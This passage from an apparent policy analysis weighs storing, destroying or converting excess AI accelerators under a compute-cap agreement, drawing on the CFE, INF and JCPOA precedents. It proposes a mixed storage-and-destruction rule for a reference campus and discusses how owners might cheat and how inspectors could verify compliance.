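The second row comes from the last four buildings at Abilene, which had few or no chillers (the machines that cool the water) in mid-January 2026. Epoch AI reports that two of the buildings were operating by 10 September and the other two by about 1 November. Builders were still working on the structures for part of that time, so a finished but stripped hall might be ready sooner.

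Leaving the cooling and power equipment in place costs the owner nothing and makes the cap very easy to reverse. Removing it fits best with redistribution, because the eight new sites need chillers, pumps and transformers anyway, and reusing them would reduce the $6.5 billion bill. An owner that stored or destroyed its racks could sell the equipment to other builders. Inspectors could check its removal partly by satellite.

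Converting the halls to ordinary servers would keep the buildings useful, but these servers need far less power per rack, so most of the campus's electrical capacity would sit idle unless the owner removed it too. Inspectors would also have to keep visiting, since the owner could reinstall accelerators one row at a time.

Iran's plant at Fordow is a discouraging precedent for conversion. The JCPOA called for it to become a nuclear, physics and technology centre, where Iran and Russia would make stable isotopes for medicine and industry. By November 2020 the isotope project had 13 centrifuges, the IAEA reported, while the 1,044 that Iran had left in place were enriching uranium again.

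Giving up the grid connection would probably cause the longest delay. The utility could promise the freed capacity, nearly 880 megawatts, to other customers, and an American owner that wanted it back would join a queue of more than 55 months. A government in a hurry could let the owner skip the queue, though it might have to cut off the new customers. The rule would also have to cover generators, because Abilene has a gas power plant on site.

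### Where the comparisons with older treaties fail

Accelerators are much smaller than anything the CFE or INF treaties covered. A compute tray holding four of them weighs 29 kilograms, according to Lenovo, and is worth about $220,000 at the assumed rack price. Two people could carry one to a van. This favours destruction over storage, because a store has to be secure every day for years, while a shredding line has to be secure for only nine months. The small size weakens the CFE precedent most, since that treaty's occasional depot inspections would be far too infrequent for items that are so easy to carry away.

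The number of accelerators makes destruction harder to verify than storage. The excess from this one campus is six times the number of weapons that all the CFE members disposed of by 1995, and more than 100 times the number of missiles under the INF Treaty. In storage, one seal can cover more than a thousand accelerators once inspectors have counted them, but destruction requires inspectors to verify every accelerator that enters the shredder. They could hardly match the INF standard of accounting for every item. If they missed 1% of the excess, the owner would keep 2,912 accelerators, equal to about 7,300 H100s.

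B300s are interchangeable, so stored ones are useful as spares, and destroying them is less worthwhile while Nvidia is selling identical chips. On balance, this favours storage unless the agreement limits production. The INF Treaty is a weak guide here because it banned new missiles of the same class. The JCPOA is also a weak guide, because an IR-2m centrifuge is of little use without a cascade, special pipework and uranium, whereas a stolen B300 would work in any compatible server.

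A reinstalled centrifuge also needs time to produce anything dangerous, while a reinstalled accelerator is useful from the first hour. Iran's breakout time was still about a month in November 2021, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Progress*, even after Iran had built up its uranium stock and added better centrifuges.

The accelerators' commercial value favours storage, at least for a short agreement, because owners would resist it less. Tanks and missiles earned nothing, so the CFE and INF treaties are weak evidence of how companies would behave when each month of delay was worth more than a billion dollars to them. Germany spent less than 10,000 marks (about €5,000) per weapon on its reductions, whereas destroying a single B300 would cost its owner about $55,000 in hardware alone. But the value of stored accelerators would also attract thieves and lead companies to lobby for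 their release.

Accelerators become outdated quickly, which favours destroying them when an agreement is meant to last, since chips returned to their owner after ten years in storage will be worth little. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the H100, then a little over three years old, brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. This weakens the comparison with Iran, whose IR-2m centrifuges were still well worth reinstalling after five years in storage.

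Old chips still pose some risk, though. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year. Its workloads included a language model with 70 billion parameters. A similar cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026. Their cluster used far more energy than new hardware would for the same work, but a government trying to evade a cap might accept the higher electricity bill.

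### A mixed rule

These traits pull in different directions, so negotiators might combine storage and destruction. One version would work like this:

1. The parties choose a baseline date before the talks began. Every accelerator a campus held on that date counts toward what its owner must give up.
2. Within 30 days of the agreement taking effect, the owner switches off the excess racks. Inspectors test them and seal them where they stand.
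3. The owner destroys a quarter of the excess within six months and half within a year, measured in H100-equivalents and starting with the oldest models.
4. The rest goes to a monitored store away from the campus within the same year, and the owner removes the cooling equipment from the emptied halls.
5. The owner may take stored accelerators as replacements, one for one and of the same model. Each failed one goes to the shredder.
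6. Over the following five years, the owner destroys the stored racks in equal yearly shares, except for a reserve of spares of up to 10% of the original excess.

The owner of the reference campus would destroy 2,023 racks in the first year. That would take about five months at 20 racks a day, and the owner could still meet the deadline at half that pace. The owner would put another 2,022 racks into storage and destroy about 324 of them a year until 404 remained.

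That reserve should be large enough. Iran took 92, 96 and 104 IR-1 centrifuges from storage in three successive reporting periods, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2020), and the IAEA counted 20 in the next. Iran therefore replaced about 6% of its 5,060 permitted machines in roughly a year. If the campus's 39,960 remaining accelerators failed at the same rate, ten years of spares would fill about 340 racks.

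Destroying the oldest models first makes no difference on a campus with only one kind of chip, but it would matter on the invented campus with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s. Under the illustrative cap, its owner would keep 40,000 B300s and have an excess of 250,000 H100-equivalents. To destroy half of that excess, oldest models first, the owner would have to destroy all the H100s and 10,000 B300s. If the quota were half of the excess chips instead, the owner could meet it by destroying 80,000 H100s, which are only about a third of the excess capacity.

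Switching the racks off and sealing them before moving them would remove most of the reward for delay. Belarus and Russia both fell behind schedule under the CFE Treaty, and their tanks stayed usable in the meantime. An owner that missed a deadline under this rule would be unable to use its racks while it caught up. Owners would dislike the early shutdown more than any other part of the rule, and it would cut off customers at short notice, so governments might have to allow more than 30 days for it.

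The rule's most obvious weakness is that it preserves the best hardware. Iran reinstalled its most powerful stored machines first, and a country leaving this agreement would do the same. After the first year, the reference campus could return to 464,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the cap. By the end of the sixth year, it could reach at most about 173,000 with its stored racks. Destroying the newest chips first would avoid this weakness, but would cost the owner more and leave it with hardware that uses more electricity for the same work.

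The yearly destruction would also depend on relations staying good for six years. If they broke down in the second year, inspectors might be unable to monitor the store when it mattered most. Monitoring can be slow to recover. VOA reported in 2023 that the IAEA had reinstalled only a fraction of the equipment it planned to set up in Iran after the previous year's removals. Keeping the store in a third country would help, if both sides could find one they trusted.

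Owners could cheat by reporting working accelerators as failed and drawing newer ones from storage, so inspectors would need to test each reported failure. Owners could also buy worn-out chips to destroy in place of their own. A register from the baseline date would prevent this, as the CFE Treaty's declarations did for old tanks.

None of these provisions would limit the production of new chips. The tracked campuses' combined excess of about 8 million H100-equivalents is only three to four months of factory output at the average 2026 rate. Owners could install new chips at sites below the cap, or in countries outside the agreement, long before the first year's destruction was complete. The mixed rule could keep individual campuses small, but without a limit on production or total holdings, it would hardly slow the growth of overall computing capacity.
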